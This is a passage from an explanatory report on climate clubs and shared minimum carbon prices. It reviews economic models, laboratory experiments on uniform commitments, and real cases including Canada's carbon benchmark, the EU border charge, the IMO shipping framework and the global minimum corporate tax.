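| Club's carbon price | Tariff on outsiders | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | Every region joins |
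| $50 | 5% or more | At least 90% as efficient as full cooperation |
| $100 | Up to 10% | Little more than countries would do alone |

At the time, the American government estimated that each ton of carbon dioxide did about $35 of damage worldwide. A club with modest tariffs could therefore support a price close to that estimate. If the damage is much higher, the club's price would be well below it, because the tariffs in the model are too low to sustain a club at $100 a ton.

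In Nordhaus's model, the tariffs also benefit the countries that impose them, so members have a reason to carry out the threat. Many other sanctions are expensive for both sides. If Europe refuses to buy Russian energy, for instance, its own consumers may have to pay more. Nordhaus finds that every region would prefer a club with penalties and a modest carbon price to having no penalties. Even regions that stay out would, because they gain more from the members' cuts than they lose from the tariffs, provided the tariffs are not too high.

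Retaliation could undo this result. If outsiders responded with their own tariffs, members would lose exports too and might drop the penalty to end the trade war. The risk would be greatest when penalizing outsiders that buy a lot from the club.

The club might also break trade rules. Cramton and colleagues say the World Trade Organization (WTO) would have to change some of its policies to allow a uniform tariff. Cooper and Stiglitz see an easier legal route for charges on carbon. They argue that letting companies emit for free is in effect a subsidy, and trade rules already let countries put duties on subsidized imports. Stiglitz adds that a country outside the club would then have a reason to introduce its own carbon price, since it would collect the money instead of its trading partners.

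### Starting with a few large countries

A tariff is a weak threat when the club is small. If only a tenth of the outsider's $200 billion market had joined, the same 3% tariff would cost it at most $600 million, and it would rather pay the tariff than spend $1.25 billion on joining. A country that refuses to join a small club might want to join a large one, so the first members need to be important markets.

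Cramton and colleagues suggest starting with China, the United States and the European Union, which together produced about half of the world's emissions at the time. Their model implies that this group would be fragile, because the EU, as the smallest of the three, would gain by leaving. Cramton and colleagues hope that public pressure and the wish to save face would keep the EU in.

Stiglitz would begin with countries that have no large fossil fuel industry, because he expects oil and coal producers to resist any agreement that reduces demand for their products. Even if a country would gain overall, its producers may have enough political influence to stop it from joining, and he thinks this is clearly true of the United States. His group might be easier to assemble, but its market would be smaller without the United States, which has since left the Paris Agreement. That departure makes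 a club that starts with all three large economies look less likely than it did in 2017.

The economists also disagree about when to use penalties. In a 2012 paper excerpted in *Views of Steven Stoft on Carbon Pricing*, Cramton and Stoft wrote that trade sanctions would typically be unnecessary. By 2017, Cramton and colleagues expected that countries would eventually need some enforcement, probably through trade. They would still start with the climate fund, which developing countries are more likely to accept than a tariff, and add penalties once climate damage was more obvious. Nordhaus's results suggest that this delay could keep countries from joining, because in his model none join until there is a tariff. The fund might attract the countries that receive money from it, but the rich countries that pay would need some other reason to join.

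## Laboratory tests of shared and separate commitments

Under the lowest-pledge rule, players may settle on a low common commitment only because they expect little of one another. They may also stay out of the agreement and leave its members to pay. Economists can't tell from theory how often either will happen, so they have turned to experiments, mostly with students who play for small sums of money.

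The most direct test is by Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*. Ockenfels had helped write the proposal they were testing. They ran the experiment with 500 participants in a Munich laboratory in 2018. They had registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder for researchers to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards.

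### Four players with unequal stakes

Participants played in groups of four. Each player started a round with some points and could invest part of them in a group project that paid all four players. Every 12 points were worth €1. Players A to D differed in how many points they had, how many they could invest and how much they got back for each point that anyone invested.

Each point a player invested returned 2.2 points to the group until the total reached 300. Beyond that, C and D gained nothing, and A and B together got back only 0.8 of a point for each point invested. The group therefore did best with a total of exactly 300. But no player got back a full point for each point they invested, so a selfish player would invest nothing.

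| Player | Starting points | Return per point invested | Most he can invest | Result if all four invest 75 | Result if he invests nothing and the others invest 80 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.4 | 100 | 245 | 296 |
| B | 120 | 0.4 | 100 | 165 | 216 |
| C | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 265 | 292 |
| D | 80 | 0.6 | 80 | 185 | 224 |

All four players gain if each invests 75. But any one of them would gain more by staying out of the agreement if the other three then committed to 80 each, the highest common minimum the rules allowed. If the players are selfish, we should therefore expect at least one to stay out of a uniform agreement.

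Each round began with the players deciding, all at once, whether to take part in the negotiation. Those who did saw who else had joined and exchanged proposals on their screens for three minutes. They could change their proposals at any time, and the computer showed what everyone would earn under each one. How they then made their commitments depended on the design:

- Under individual commitments, each player committed to an amount that he chose himself. He could suggest amounts for the others, but his suggestions did not bind them.
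- Under a complex common commitment, each player proposed a list with an amount for every participant. The list became binding only if all of them chose the same one.
- Under a uniform common commitment, each player proposed one minimum for all the participants, and the lowest proposal became binding.

All four players then invested. In the version with enforcement, players had to invest at least as much as they had committed. Those who had stayed out, or whose talks had failed, could invest whatever they liked. Each person played under only one design, for five rounds, with a new anonymous group each round. The instructions did not mention the climate.

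### Results with and without enforcement

The table shows how many players took part in the negotiations and how much all players invested, including those who stayed out. Investment is a percentage of the best total.

| | Individual | Complex | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal players, enforced: took part | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Unequal players, enforced: investment | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Unequal players, not enforced: took part | 83% | 89% | 87% |
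| Unequal players, not enforced: investment | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| Identical players, enforced: took part | 83% | 74% | 63% |
| Identical players, enforced: investment | 41% | 58% | 57% |

With enforcement and unequal players, the uniform design led to much higher investment than the other two. Players who took part in the uniform negotiations committed to 89% of the best level on average, and to 96% when all four joined. The average under individual commitments was 48%, which is still far more than selfish players would offer, so many participants must have cared about something besides their own earnings.

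Only 43% of complex negotiations produced an agreement, although the groups that did agree reached 87% of the best level. Lack of time does not seem to have been the problem, since most players said afterwards that they had not needed more. They had plenty to disagree about. Player A could argue that everyone should invest the same amount, while Player D, who had the least, could argue that everyone should invest the same share of their points. Reaching a total of 300 would take a 60% share from everyone, but A would then owe 120 points and could invest only 100. No list that added up to 300 left all four with the same earnings.

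If every complex negotiation had reached agreement, with the same average commitment as those that did, the average across all players would have been about 77%, slightly more than the 73% under the uniform design. This estimate is probably too high, because the groups that agreed may have been unusually cooperative. Still, it suggests that the uniform design beat the complex one mainly because negotiations under the uniform design could not break down.

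Fewer players stayed out of the negotiations than would have if all had been selfish. On average, more than three of the four players joined the uniform negotiations. But Schmidt and Ockenfels estimate in a regression that participation in the enforced games fell by about two percentage points a round, and five rounds are too few to show where that decline would end.

Without enforcement, players under the uniform design still invested 52% of the best total, although purely selfish players would have broken any agreement and invested nothing. That 52% was more than players invested under either of the other designs, even when those were enforced. Under individual commitments, players promised more when their promises were not binding (65% of the best level, compared with 40% when they were binding) but invested less.

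Enforcement raised investment by 31 percentage points under the uniform design, 14 under the complex one and 11 under individual commitments. This fits Cramton and colleagues' argument about drivers who set their own speed limits.

### When the players are identical

Schmidt and Ockenfels also tested the three designs with identical players. A complex agreement should then be easier to reach, because equal investments are the obvious choice. Players invested almost the same amount under the complex and uniform designs, and less under individual commitments. Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that the uniform design did so well among unequal players mainly because those players had no obvious agreement to settle on.

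That explains only part of the change. The average commitment in complex negotiations rose from 37% of the best level to about 57%, but about half of these negotiations still failed. The gap between the designs closed mostly because total investment fell by 26 percentage points under the uniform design, while it rose by only 10 under the complex one.

One reason is that only 63% of the identical players joined the uniform negotiations, compared with 82% of the unequal ones. The identical players may have stayed out more often because they had more to gain by it. If the other three players committed as much as they could, staying out would gain an identical player about 53 points and an unequal player 42 on average. A single number seems to help unequal parties avoid arguing about who should do more, but it does not remove the temptation to let others do the work.

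### How the design favoured a uniform commitment

The players could reach the best total of 300 if each of the four invested 75, which all of them were able to do. Each point invested also cost every player the same, so dividing the total equally wasted nothing. This represents a common carbon price reasonably well, but it represents an equal limit on quantities less well, because such a limit would leave some countries' cheap cuts unmade.

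The players also wanted almost the same minimum. A and B wanted everyone to invest 85 (the rules limited them to 80), and C and D wanted 75. The least willing player therefore hardly held the others back. A government could hold others back much more, since some might want a carbon price of zero.

A small change to the game shows how much this matters. Suppose D gained nothing from investments beyond a total of 160. The best total would still be 300, because the other three would together get back 1.6 points for each further point invested. But a selfish D would propose a minimum of only 40 points each, and the four would commit to 160 points, or 53% of the best total. That is not much more than players actually invested under the other two designs.

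Nobody needed compensation in the real experiment either, because even the players who gained least from the project finished 45 points ahead when all four invested 75. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the kind of unequal costs that led Cramton and colleagues to propose a climate fund.

The instructions may have helped as well. In the uniform design, A and B read that they could raise their earnings "without risk" by proposing 80, and C and D read the same about 75. The advice was correct, and real negotiators would have advisers who could work this out. But some students may have taken it as a hint, so the experiment is better evidence of how people behave once they understand the rule than of whether they would discover its advantages themselves.

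The uniform design also made agreement automatic, because anyone who joined had already accepted being bound by the lowest proposal. A complex agreement required everyone to choose the same list. The experiment changed both what the players negotiated and what happened if they disagreed, so it cannot separate the two effects. Governments that wanted a common carbon price would first have to agree to use the lowest-proposal rule.

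Schmidt and Ockenfels caution that the same change might not increase cooperation outside the laboratory, where the number of parties could matter. Like Cramton and colleagues, they do not recommend the lowest-pledge rule for all countries. They would start with a climate club of large economies and bring in others later with payments and border taxes.

### A simulated climate conference

*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) reports an experiment closer to real diplomacy, conducted with student clubs that hold mock United Nations conferences. Six universities in Germany and Switzerland each held a one-day conference with two committees. In each committee, ten students represented Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. The students had prepared for almost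 eight hours on average, and each had written a paper on their country's position. They received a flat payment regardless of the outcome.

One committee at each conference negotiated a non-binding goal for world emissions. Each country that voted for the resolution then chose its own binding cuts for 2030, 2040 and 2050. The other committee negotiated a binding carbon price for each of those years, and the same price applied to every country that voted for it. A resolution needed five votes to pass. If a country voted against it, the organizers assumed that its emissions would rise to 40% above their 2010 level.

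To make the results comparable, the organizers told delegates that a carbon price of $60 a ton would keep emissions at their 2010 level, $120 would cut them by 40%, and $180 would cut them by 80%. The committees that negotiated a carbon price cut emissions by an average of about 20% over the three years, compared with about 5% in the committees that relied on individual commitments.

With only six conferences, that overall difference could plausibly be due to chance (P = .163). The evidence is stronger for 2050, when the fitted trend implies cuts of about 50% under a common price and 18% under individual commitments. In 2030, emissions were about 8% above their 2010 level in both kinds of committee. The common price made delegates more ambitious only about distant years, for which real governments would find it easy to make promises that their successors would have to keep.

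More delegates supported a common price (93%) than the resolutions with individual commitments (80%). Hofmann and colleagues had expected the reverse, since a country could vote for individual commitments and then promise very little. The American delegates voted against individual commitments at five of the six conferences, and the Russian and Saudi delegates at three each, often to make the point that climate policy harmed their country. They may have been playing their roles well, but their votes also lowered the average cut, because the organizers assumed that these countries would do nothing.

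Russian and Saudi delegates offered to vote for the common price if the others kept it low, and the others often agreed. Hofmann and colleagues think that the other countries would probably have chosen much higher prices, especially for 2030, if the reluctant ones had stayed out.

Delegates in the carbon-price committees also had a reason to join that the others lacked, because the organizers told them that countries had already agreed to introduce a common price and that members would tax carbon-intensive imports from outsiders. This border tax is a second difference, although Hofmann and colleagues say the committees differed only in the kind of commitment they negotiated. In effect, the study compared the Paris design with a version of Nordhaus's climate club.

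The organizers told delegates that a later conference would deal with payments to poorer countries. This made a common price easier to negotiate, and some delegates from developing countries accepted it partly because they expected to win payments later.

Under individual commitments, the countries' average results ranged from a cut of almost 55% to an increase of 33%, while under a common price all of them cut by between 12% and 22%. The experiment may have understated what a common price could achieve, because the European Union and Japan sometimes offered to charge more than the common minimum and the organizers did not count these offers.

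The conferences also help with a weakness of the Munich experiment, in which a rule turned the lowest proposal into an agreement. The conference delegates had no such rule and settled on a price by debating and voting.

### Larger groups and groups that settle for little

Earlier experiments had shown that the lowest-pledge rule could work well when everyone had to take part. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) reports that in a 2008 experiment by Henrik Orzen, groups of four often reached full efficiency by the final round. The paper's own experiment used groups of ten and tested whether people would join voluntarily.

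In one version, members had to contribute the amount that was best for the members as a group. In another, they had to contribute half as much. Theory predicted that three players would join on the strict terms and six on the easier ones, the same numbers as in the example of ten equal countries and their carbon prices. Few players joined on the strict terms, as expected, but the easier terms did not attract any more. This counts against the hope that a modest agreement will attract enough extra countries to make up for asking less of each.

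More players joined when members could propose the minimum and the lowest proposal became binding. Dannenberg and colleagues think people are more willing to join when they can influence what the agreement will require. Even so, some players stayed out, and members became less willing to contribute when others benefited without doing so. *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), the published version of the study, concludes that voluntary coalitions produced less cooperation than a rule that covered everyone.

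But covering everyone did not guarantee success. Hofmann and colleagues report that when all players had to take part, about 60% of the groups raised their minimum over time until it was close to the best level. The other 40% kept it low throughout. Theory had pointed to this weakness, which economists call a weakest-link problem. It probably becomes harder to overcome as a group grows, because one low proposal holds everyone back.

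People may also accept a minimum more readily when they don't have to choose its level. Hofmann and colleagues cite two experiments in which the experimenters set a minimum below the efficient level and a large majority of players voted for it. In another experiment, by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, players could set up an institution that forced its members to contribute everything they had. Players set one up in about half of all cases, usually with everyone taking part.

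### Broken promises in lasting groups

The players in Munich met a new group in every round, but governments deal with the same partners for decades and can remember who broke a promise. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect in the voluntary provision* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) studied the Paris rule that each new pledge should go beyond the last. Its groups of four identical players stayed together for five phases of five rounds each, and in most versions of the game a player's contribution could not fall during a phase.

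Alt and colleagues measured cooperation on a scale where 0 is what selfish players would contribute and 100 is what would be best for the group. Players averaged about 38 when they could contribute whatever they liked in every round. Players who could not lower their contributions averaged 24.5, because they started low to avoid getting stuck with a high contribution while others gave little.

In two further versions, the players proposed a minimum before each phase, and the lowest proposal became the group's minimum. When this minimum was binding, average cooperation doubled to 49.3. When it was only a recommendation, the average was about 34, and the improvement over having no minimum could have been due to chance.

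In the opening phase, cooperation was higher with a recommended minimum (48.6) than with a binding one (41.9). By the last phase, it had fallen to about 30 with the recommended minimum and risen to 54.8 with the binding one. Each player who contributed less than the recommended minimum lowered the next phase's minimum by about eight points on average. Most of the decline came from players who had kept to the minimum at the start and cut back when others contributed less than it.

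This makes the 52% that Schmidt and Ockenfels found without enforcement look less reassuring. The lasting groups may not be the only reason for the different results, because the experiments also differ in other ways. For example, the players in Munich could exchange proposals for three minutes and did not have to worry about being unable to reduce their investments. But a common carbon price would have to survive repeated disappointments, and in this respect the game with lasting groups is closer to what governments face.

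Even the binding minimum took time to work, starting at about 19 on the same scale and reaching about 40 only in the third phase. Average cooperation never rose above 65. In Munich, where the instructions explained the benefits of a high proposal, commitments were much closer to the best level. Alt and colleagues' players also had identical costs. In earlier experiments they review, minimums worked particularly well among unequal players when the rules also shared the cost more evenly.

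### More frequent separate commitments

Separate commitments can also produce more cooperation than they did in Munich. *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) again used groups of four that stayed together. Each player received 100 points in each of five rounds, and every point contributed gave half a point to each member of the group. Some players made one contribution per round, while others could contribute in five steps and see after each step how the rest of their group had responded.

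Players who decided once per round contributed 31.5 points on average, and those who decided five times contributed 59.5. Gallier and colleagues explain that players who can contribute in steps can risk a small amount first and give more if the others do the same. They found that a rule against lowering contributions from one round to the next did not help.

The players in this experiment reciprocated without any common commitment, which weakens the claim that countries need a shared number to reciprocate. But the players made real payments at every step and could see what the others paid immediately. Governments that met more often would mostly exchange new promises, unless they could also see how much the others had cut emissions since the last meeting.

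## Shared minimum prices and rates in practice

In most of these experiments, a computer could enforce the agreed minimum, but governments have to enforce theirs themselves. They also have to keep it in place through elections and despite objections from members that would rather pay less. The table lists six attempts to adopt a shared price or rate, or at least move towards one.

| | Shared number | Who set it | What outsiders face | How it has fared |
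|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's benchmark for its provinces | One headline carbon price | The federal government | A federal charge | Consumer charge ended in 2025, industrial price path lowered in 2026 |
| IMF staff's price floor | Three carbon prices, by income | IMF economists | Possibly a border charge | Still a proposal |
| EU border charge | The EU's permit price | The EU's permit market | A charge on some of their exports | In force since January 2026 |
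| Shipping framework | Two carbon prices for all large ships | Members of the UN's shipping agency | The same rules in members' ports | Approved in April 2025, but not adopted |
| Carbon-market coalition | None | Each member sets its own price | Nothing | Launched in November 2025 |
| Minimum corporate tax | A 15% rate | More than 130 governments | Other countries collect the missing tax | In force, with American groups exempt from part of it |

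### Canada's price for its provinces

Canada's system resembles the minimum price that Cramton and colleagues proposed, with provinces in place of countries. Since 2019, each province has been able to use its own carbon tax or permit market if that policy meets a federal standard called the benchmark. The federal government applies its own system in provinces that fall short. The federal system originally combined a fuel charge, which households paid through petrol and heating bills, with a separate price for large industrial emitters.

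The fuel charge began at C$20 a ton in 2019, according to Mondaq's *Canada’s Carbon Markets In Transition*, and had reached C$80 by 2024. Ottawa returned most of the money to households in payments that did not depend on how much fuel they used, but many Canadians doubted they were getting back as much as they paid.

In October 2023 the federal government suspended the charge on heating oil for three years. This mainly helped the Atlantic provinces, where heating oil is common. Most families on the prairies heat with natural gas and still had to pay, so Saskatchewan's government stopped collecting the charge on home heating gas a few months later. Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and ended the consumer charge everywhere from 1 April. British Columbia dropped its own consumer carbon tax on the same day, while Québec kept a permit market that covers motor fuel.

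The industrial price stayed in place, but at a lower level. Under the old schedule it would have reached C$170 a ton by 2030. Alberta, Canada's main oil producer, froze its price at C$95 in May 2025. A year later, Carney and Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, agreed on C$100 from 2027, C$115 in 2030 and C$130 by 2035.

Ottawa then gave every other province the same schedule, quietly changing the national figures after the Alberta announcement, according to the local news site paNOW (2026). According to a news story on the deal that RBC Wealth Management reposted, Ottawa had little choice because a judge had ruled in 2021 that it must treat all provinces equally on carbon pricing. The ruling made Canada's benchmark work rather like the lowest-pledge rule. Once Ottawa accepted a lower price for its most reluctant large province, the national minimum for 2030 fell by about a third.

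Alberta did not get everything it wanted either. Smith told the Western Standard that she would have preferred to stay at C$95 (*Smith says Alberta's industrial carbon tax floor agreement is a win*). But she could not simply refuse a minimum carbon price, because Canada's Supreme Court has confirmed that the federal government may set one. Ottawa was also helping her pursue an oil pipeline to the Pacific coast, which was in effect a side payment for accepting a higher price, though the pipeline may raise emissions.

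The headline price also overstates what companies pay to emit. A Canadian factory pays only for emissions above a standard that depends on how much it produces. Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tons and its standard allows 80,000. At C$95 a ton, it would owe C$1.9 million for the other 20,000. It can instead buy credits from factories that beat their standards. In Alberta, credits have traded for as little as C$20, according to Blakes, a Canadian law firm. At that price, the factory pays C$400,000 and saves only C$20 for each ton it avoids. Under the averaging method of Cramton and colleagues, which values free permits at their market price, the factory's carbon price would be C$20 rather than C$95.

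Credits become cheap when the standards are too easy to beat. Rivers (2026), in *One Federation, Many Prices*, blames the test Ottawa uses to judge whether a province's standards are strict enough, calling it subjective and opaque. The Alberta deal addresses the problem by also setting a minimum price for the credits themselves, which the consultancy GLJ (2026) lists as C$60 in 2030, rising to C$110 in 2040. Even so, a Canadian Climate Institute study concluded that the deal would do little to reduce emissions, according to The Canadian Press' *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada’s emissions* (2026).

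Provinces may eventually trade credits with one another, which would bring their actual prices closer together. A working group on linking the provincial markets first met in October 2026, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Federal, provincial, and territorial governments launch working group to boost cooperation* (2026). But in November the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, was still calling for an end to the industrial price, according to Western Standard's *Carney invokes Smith's carbon pricing deal against Poilievre*. He calls it "a tax on making things in Canada". The benchmark protects a factory in Alberta from being undercut by one in Ontario, but not from competitors in the United States, which has no national carbon price.

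### Three prices for three income groups

Ian Parry, Simon Black and James Roaf of the IMF proposed an international version in 2021. They suggested starting with a few large emitters, because a small group could agree more easily and still cover most of the world's emissions. By 2030, rich members would charge at least $75 a ton, middle-income members such as China at least $50, and poorer ones such as India at least $25. A country could instead use other policies if they cut emissions by as much as the price would.

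They calculated that six participants (Canada, China, the European Union, India, the United Kingdom and the United States) would be enough, together with existing policies, to cut world emissions in 2030 to 23% below their expected level. That cut would have put the world on a path to keep warming below 2°C.

Carbon prices of $75, $50 and $25 a ton are in the ratio 3:2:1, and countries that agreed to keep that ratio would still have only one number to negotiate. However, charging different prices makes the same total cut in emissions more expensive. In three economies of equal size, where each dollar on the carbon price cuts emissions by a million tons, these prices would cut 150 million tons for about $4.4 billion. If all three charged $50, they would make the same cut for $3.75 billion, but the poorest would pay $1.25 billion instead of about $310 million. The lower price saves it that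 difference without any payment from abroad.

Voters in rich countries may find this easier to accept than Cramton and colleagues' climate fund. Neither approach solves the problems posed by the United States and Canada. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and Canada's new schedule shows how hard it is to tell whether a country meets the minimum price. At about 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar, Canada's headline price for 2030 is worth about US$80, which is above the US$75 minimum. But the minimum price for Alberta's credits is worth only about US$42, and Rivers estimates that the industrial systems cover only about 40% of Canada's emissions.

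### The EU's border charge

The European Union put a price on carbon without waiting for other countries to agree on one. Its factories and power stations need permits for their emissions, and since January 2026 importers have had to pay a matching charge on iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. Importers buy certificates at the EU's permit price and can subtract any carbon price already paid where the goods were made.

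Suppose making a ton of steel causes two tons of emissions and a permit costs €75 per ton, so the full charge is €150. If the steelmaker's country has a carbon price of €25, the importer pays €100 and the other €50 goes to that country's government. If the carbon price there is also €75, the importer pays nothing. This gives other governments the incentive to price carbon that Stiglitz described.

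For now the incentive is weak, because EU producers still receive many of their permits free and the charge on imports is reduced to match. A foreign steelmaker whose emissions match the EU's benchmark pays for 2.5% of them in 2026. In the example, if the benchmark is also two tons, the charge is less than €4 a ton of steel. The share will rise to 100% by 2034. The EU has also exempted anyone who imports less than 50 tons of most of these goods a year, which removes most importers from the scheme but only about 1% of the emissions.

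Several governments introduced or widened carbon pricing while the EU was preparing its border charge. Brazil passed a law for a permit market at the end of 2024, and Turkey did so in July 2025. China extended its national market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and India has been setting up a market for heavy industry. Turkey is the best evidence that the border charge influenced these decisions, because the EU is its largest customer. The evidence is weaker for China, which had planned to add more industries long before and whose permits have cost a small fraction of the EU's.

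Even a full charge would give most governments little reason to price emissions across their whole economy. For example, a country might emit 500 million tons a year, five million of them from making goods for the EU that are subject to the charge. At €75 a ton, the charge would cost €375 million. The country could collect that money itself by pricing carbon only in the factories that make those goods. If it charged €75 a ton on all its emissions and cut them by a fifth, the cuts would cost €3.75 billion, ten times as much as the border charge. Nordhaus's uniform tariff would be harder to avoid this way, because a country would have to adopt the club's price across its whole economy.

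Other countries have also pushed back. Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. That August, in a joint statement on trade with the United States, the EU promised to work on giving small American businesses more flexibility. The charge has survived because it is European law and importers pay it inside the EU, so no foreign government has to consent. But for the same reason, no other country has promised to charge the EU's price.

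Before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate conference in Belém in November 2025, its finance ministry suggested a coalition to bring carbon markets together. Members would share a limit on emissions from heavy industry and put a charge on imports from non-members. The coalition that Brazil, China, the EU and others launched at Belém was less demanding. Members agreed to cooperate on measuring emissions and accounting for carbon in traded goods, but each kept its own carbon price. Common measurements would make a shared minimum price easier to check later, but this does not give members a reason to raise their prices now.

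### The shipping framework

International shipping looked better suited to a shared emissions price. Ships from different countries burn the same fuels and compete for the same cargo, and owners can avoid a country's rules by registering their ships under another flag. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, already sets pollution rules for nearly the whole world fleet. In April 2025, 63 of its members voted for a plan to price ships' emissions and 16 voted against it.

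The plan, called the Net-Zero Framework, would cover ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tons. These produce 85% of the carbon dioxide from international shipping, according to the IMO (2025). The rules would be the same for every flag, with no lower price for poorer countries. Members would also apply the rules to ships from countries outside the treaty when they use members' ports, because members must not treat those ships more favourably than their own.

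The plan has two carbon prices, however, and neither applies to all of a ship's emissions. According to *IMO MEPC 83*, a summary by the Norwegian ship certifier DNV, each ship's fuel has two targets for emissions per unit of energy, a lenient one and a strict one. The owner pays $380 for each ton above the lenient target and $100 for each ton between the two targets. A ship that beats the strict target earns credits, which its owner can sell.

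Suppose a ship emits 10,000 tons in a year, but would have emitted 9,600 tons if its fuel had met the lenient target and 8,300 if it had met the strict one. Its owner pays $152,000 for the 400 tons above the lenient target and $130,000 for the 1,300 tons between the two targets. The total of $282,000 averages about $28 for each ton the ship emitted, but switching to cleaner fuel would at first save the owner $380 for each ton of emissions avoided.

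Fuel prices help explain why the planners used two prices. In October 2026, ordinary fuel oil cost $22.78 per gigajoule in Singapore and sustainable methanol cost $48.47, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026). Producing and burning a gigajoule of fuel oil causes roughly 93 kilograms of emissions. Even if methanol caused none, switching would cost about $275 per ton avoided, so an owner would switch to avoid a $380 charge but not a $100 one. A single price of $380 on all emissions would also have persuaded owners to switch, but the ship in the example would then have paid $3.8 million.

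All the money would go into a fund managed by the IMO. The fund would help poorer countries, especially those that the change would hurt most, and reward ships that use very clean fuels. Cramton and colleagues would instead let each country keep its carbon revenue. The fund was one of the hardest parts of the shipping plan to defend.

The American government opposed it from the start. In August 2025 Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025) called the plan a "global carbon tax" in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. Before members met in October to adopt it, the administration said it was considering sanctions, higher port fees and a ban from American ports if the plan passed.

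On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). China, India and Panama had supported the plan in April but voted for the delay, and Japan, Greece and Cyprus abstained. Postponing the decision took only a simple majority, while adopting the plan would have required two-thirds.

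Nordhaus wanted members of a climate club to penalize outsiders, but here the most powerful outsider, the United States, threatened countries that were about to join. That is a serious problem for any shared minimum, because a government that would accept the cost of the rule may not accept American sanctions as well. The threats may not explain every changed vote, though, since some governments had other doubts about the plan.

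IMO members were still almost evenly divided in the spring of 2026. Schandert (2026), in *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*, counted 55 countries that spoke for the framework and its carbon price and 51 that wanted to weaken or reopen it. Some of the alternatives had no carbon price. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, lists the European Union, Britain, Australia and Canada among the supporters, and the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the opponents.

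A working group met in November and failed to agree on a text. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reports growing support for letting shipping companies pay directly for green projects instead of paying into the fund. A minority of mainly oil-producing countries wanted one target instead of two. Several delegations argued that the treaty does not allow compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Talks on a pact at the COP31 climate conference had collapsed on 22 November in a dispute over fossil fuels, which did not help the mood, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*.

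By 3 December 2026, governments were about to postpone the decision again. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, reports that the rules were expected to take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, and that negotiations on the emissions targets and the two price levels had been reopened. The committee still had to approve this outcome the next day. Members can adopt a substantial change to the text only after it has circulated among them for six months.

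Many shipping companies would prefer an agreement. Before the December meeting, 107 shipping organizations urged governments to agree on a workable global framework to avoid different rules in each region. Competing companies have a reason to want a common rule, much as Cramton and colleagues would expect. But governments cast the votes, and oil-exporting countries worry more about demand for their fuel than about fair competition between ships.

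### The minimum corporate tax

Schmidt and Ockenfels, who ran the Munich experiment, name the global minimum corporate tax as a similar commitment outside climate policy. Governments had long cut their tax rates to attract companies and profits from other countries, but when all of them did it, they all lost revenue. In October 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of €750 million or more should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The rule took effect in the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and elsewhere from 2024.

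Other countries can collect the tax that a low-tax country does not. Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. The group owes another €10 million to reach the 15% minimum. The low-tax country can collect this itself, and if it does not, Germany can. If a group's home country has not adopted the rules, other countries where the group operates can collect the tax.

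A low-tax country therefore has little reason to stay out, since it would give up €10 million in revenue that the company would still pay to other governments. A country that refuses to price carbon, by contrast, keeps most of the savings from its cheaper emissions. Governments also profit from enforcing the minimum tax, whereas they impose trade sanctions at their own expense.

A group can pay less than the 15% minimum because tax officials first set aside an amount of profit that depends on its wages, buildings and machines in the country. If this amount is €40 million in the example, the extra 10% applies only to the other €60 million. The group then pays €11 million in total, or 11% of its profit. Governments agreed to this exception because they were mainly worried about profits that companies book in places where they do little business. The exception also lets countries keep using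 low taxes to compete for factories.

American groups then obtained a larger exception. The United States had supported the 2021 agreement, but Congress never enacted the rules, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the country. Republicans in Congress drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries whose taxes they considered unfair. In June the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from the rules that let one country collect tax on profits earned in another, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider group of about 147 countries and territories accepted the exemption in January 2026.

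American groups must still pay the minimum in countries that collect it on profits earned within their borders. Elsewhere, the only minimum tax they now face is the United States' own tax on foreign profits, which has a lower rate and combines profits from different countries. If an American group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 30% and another $100 million in one that does not tax it, its average rate is 15% and it owes the United States nothing more. A German group with the same profits could owe up to $15 million on the untaxed $100 million.

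The exemption also gives low-tax countries a new reason not to collect the minimum tax, since this could attract American companies. But they would lose revenue from all other companies, so many will probably keep the tax. Governments are meanwhile rewriting their own laws. Canada proposed new exceptions to its minimum tax in Bill C-31, according to the accounting firm EY.

### What held, and what gave way

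A shared minimum lasted best when somebody could collect money from those who fell short without their permission. Ottawa can do this in the provinces, the EU at its border, and countries with the minimum tax through companies operating on their territory. The shipping framework would have worked similarly through the ports, but its supporters first had to win a vote.

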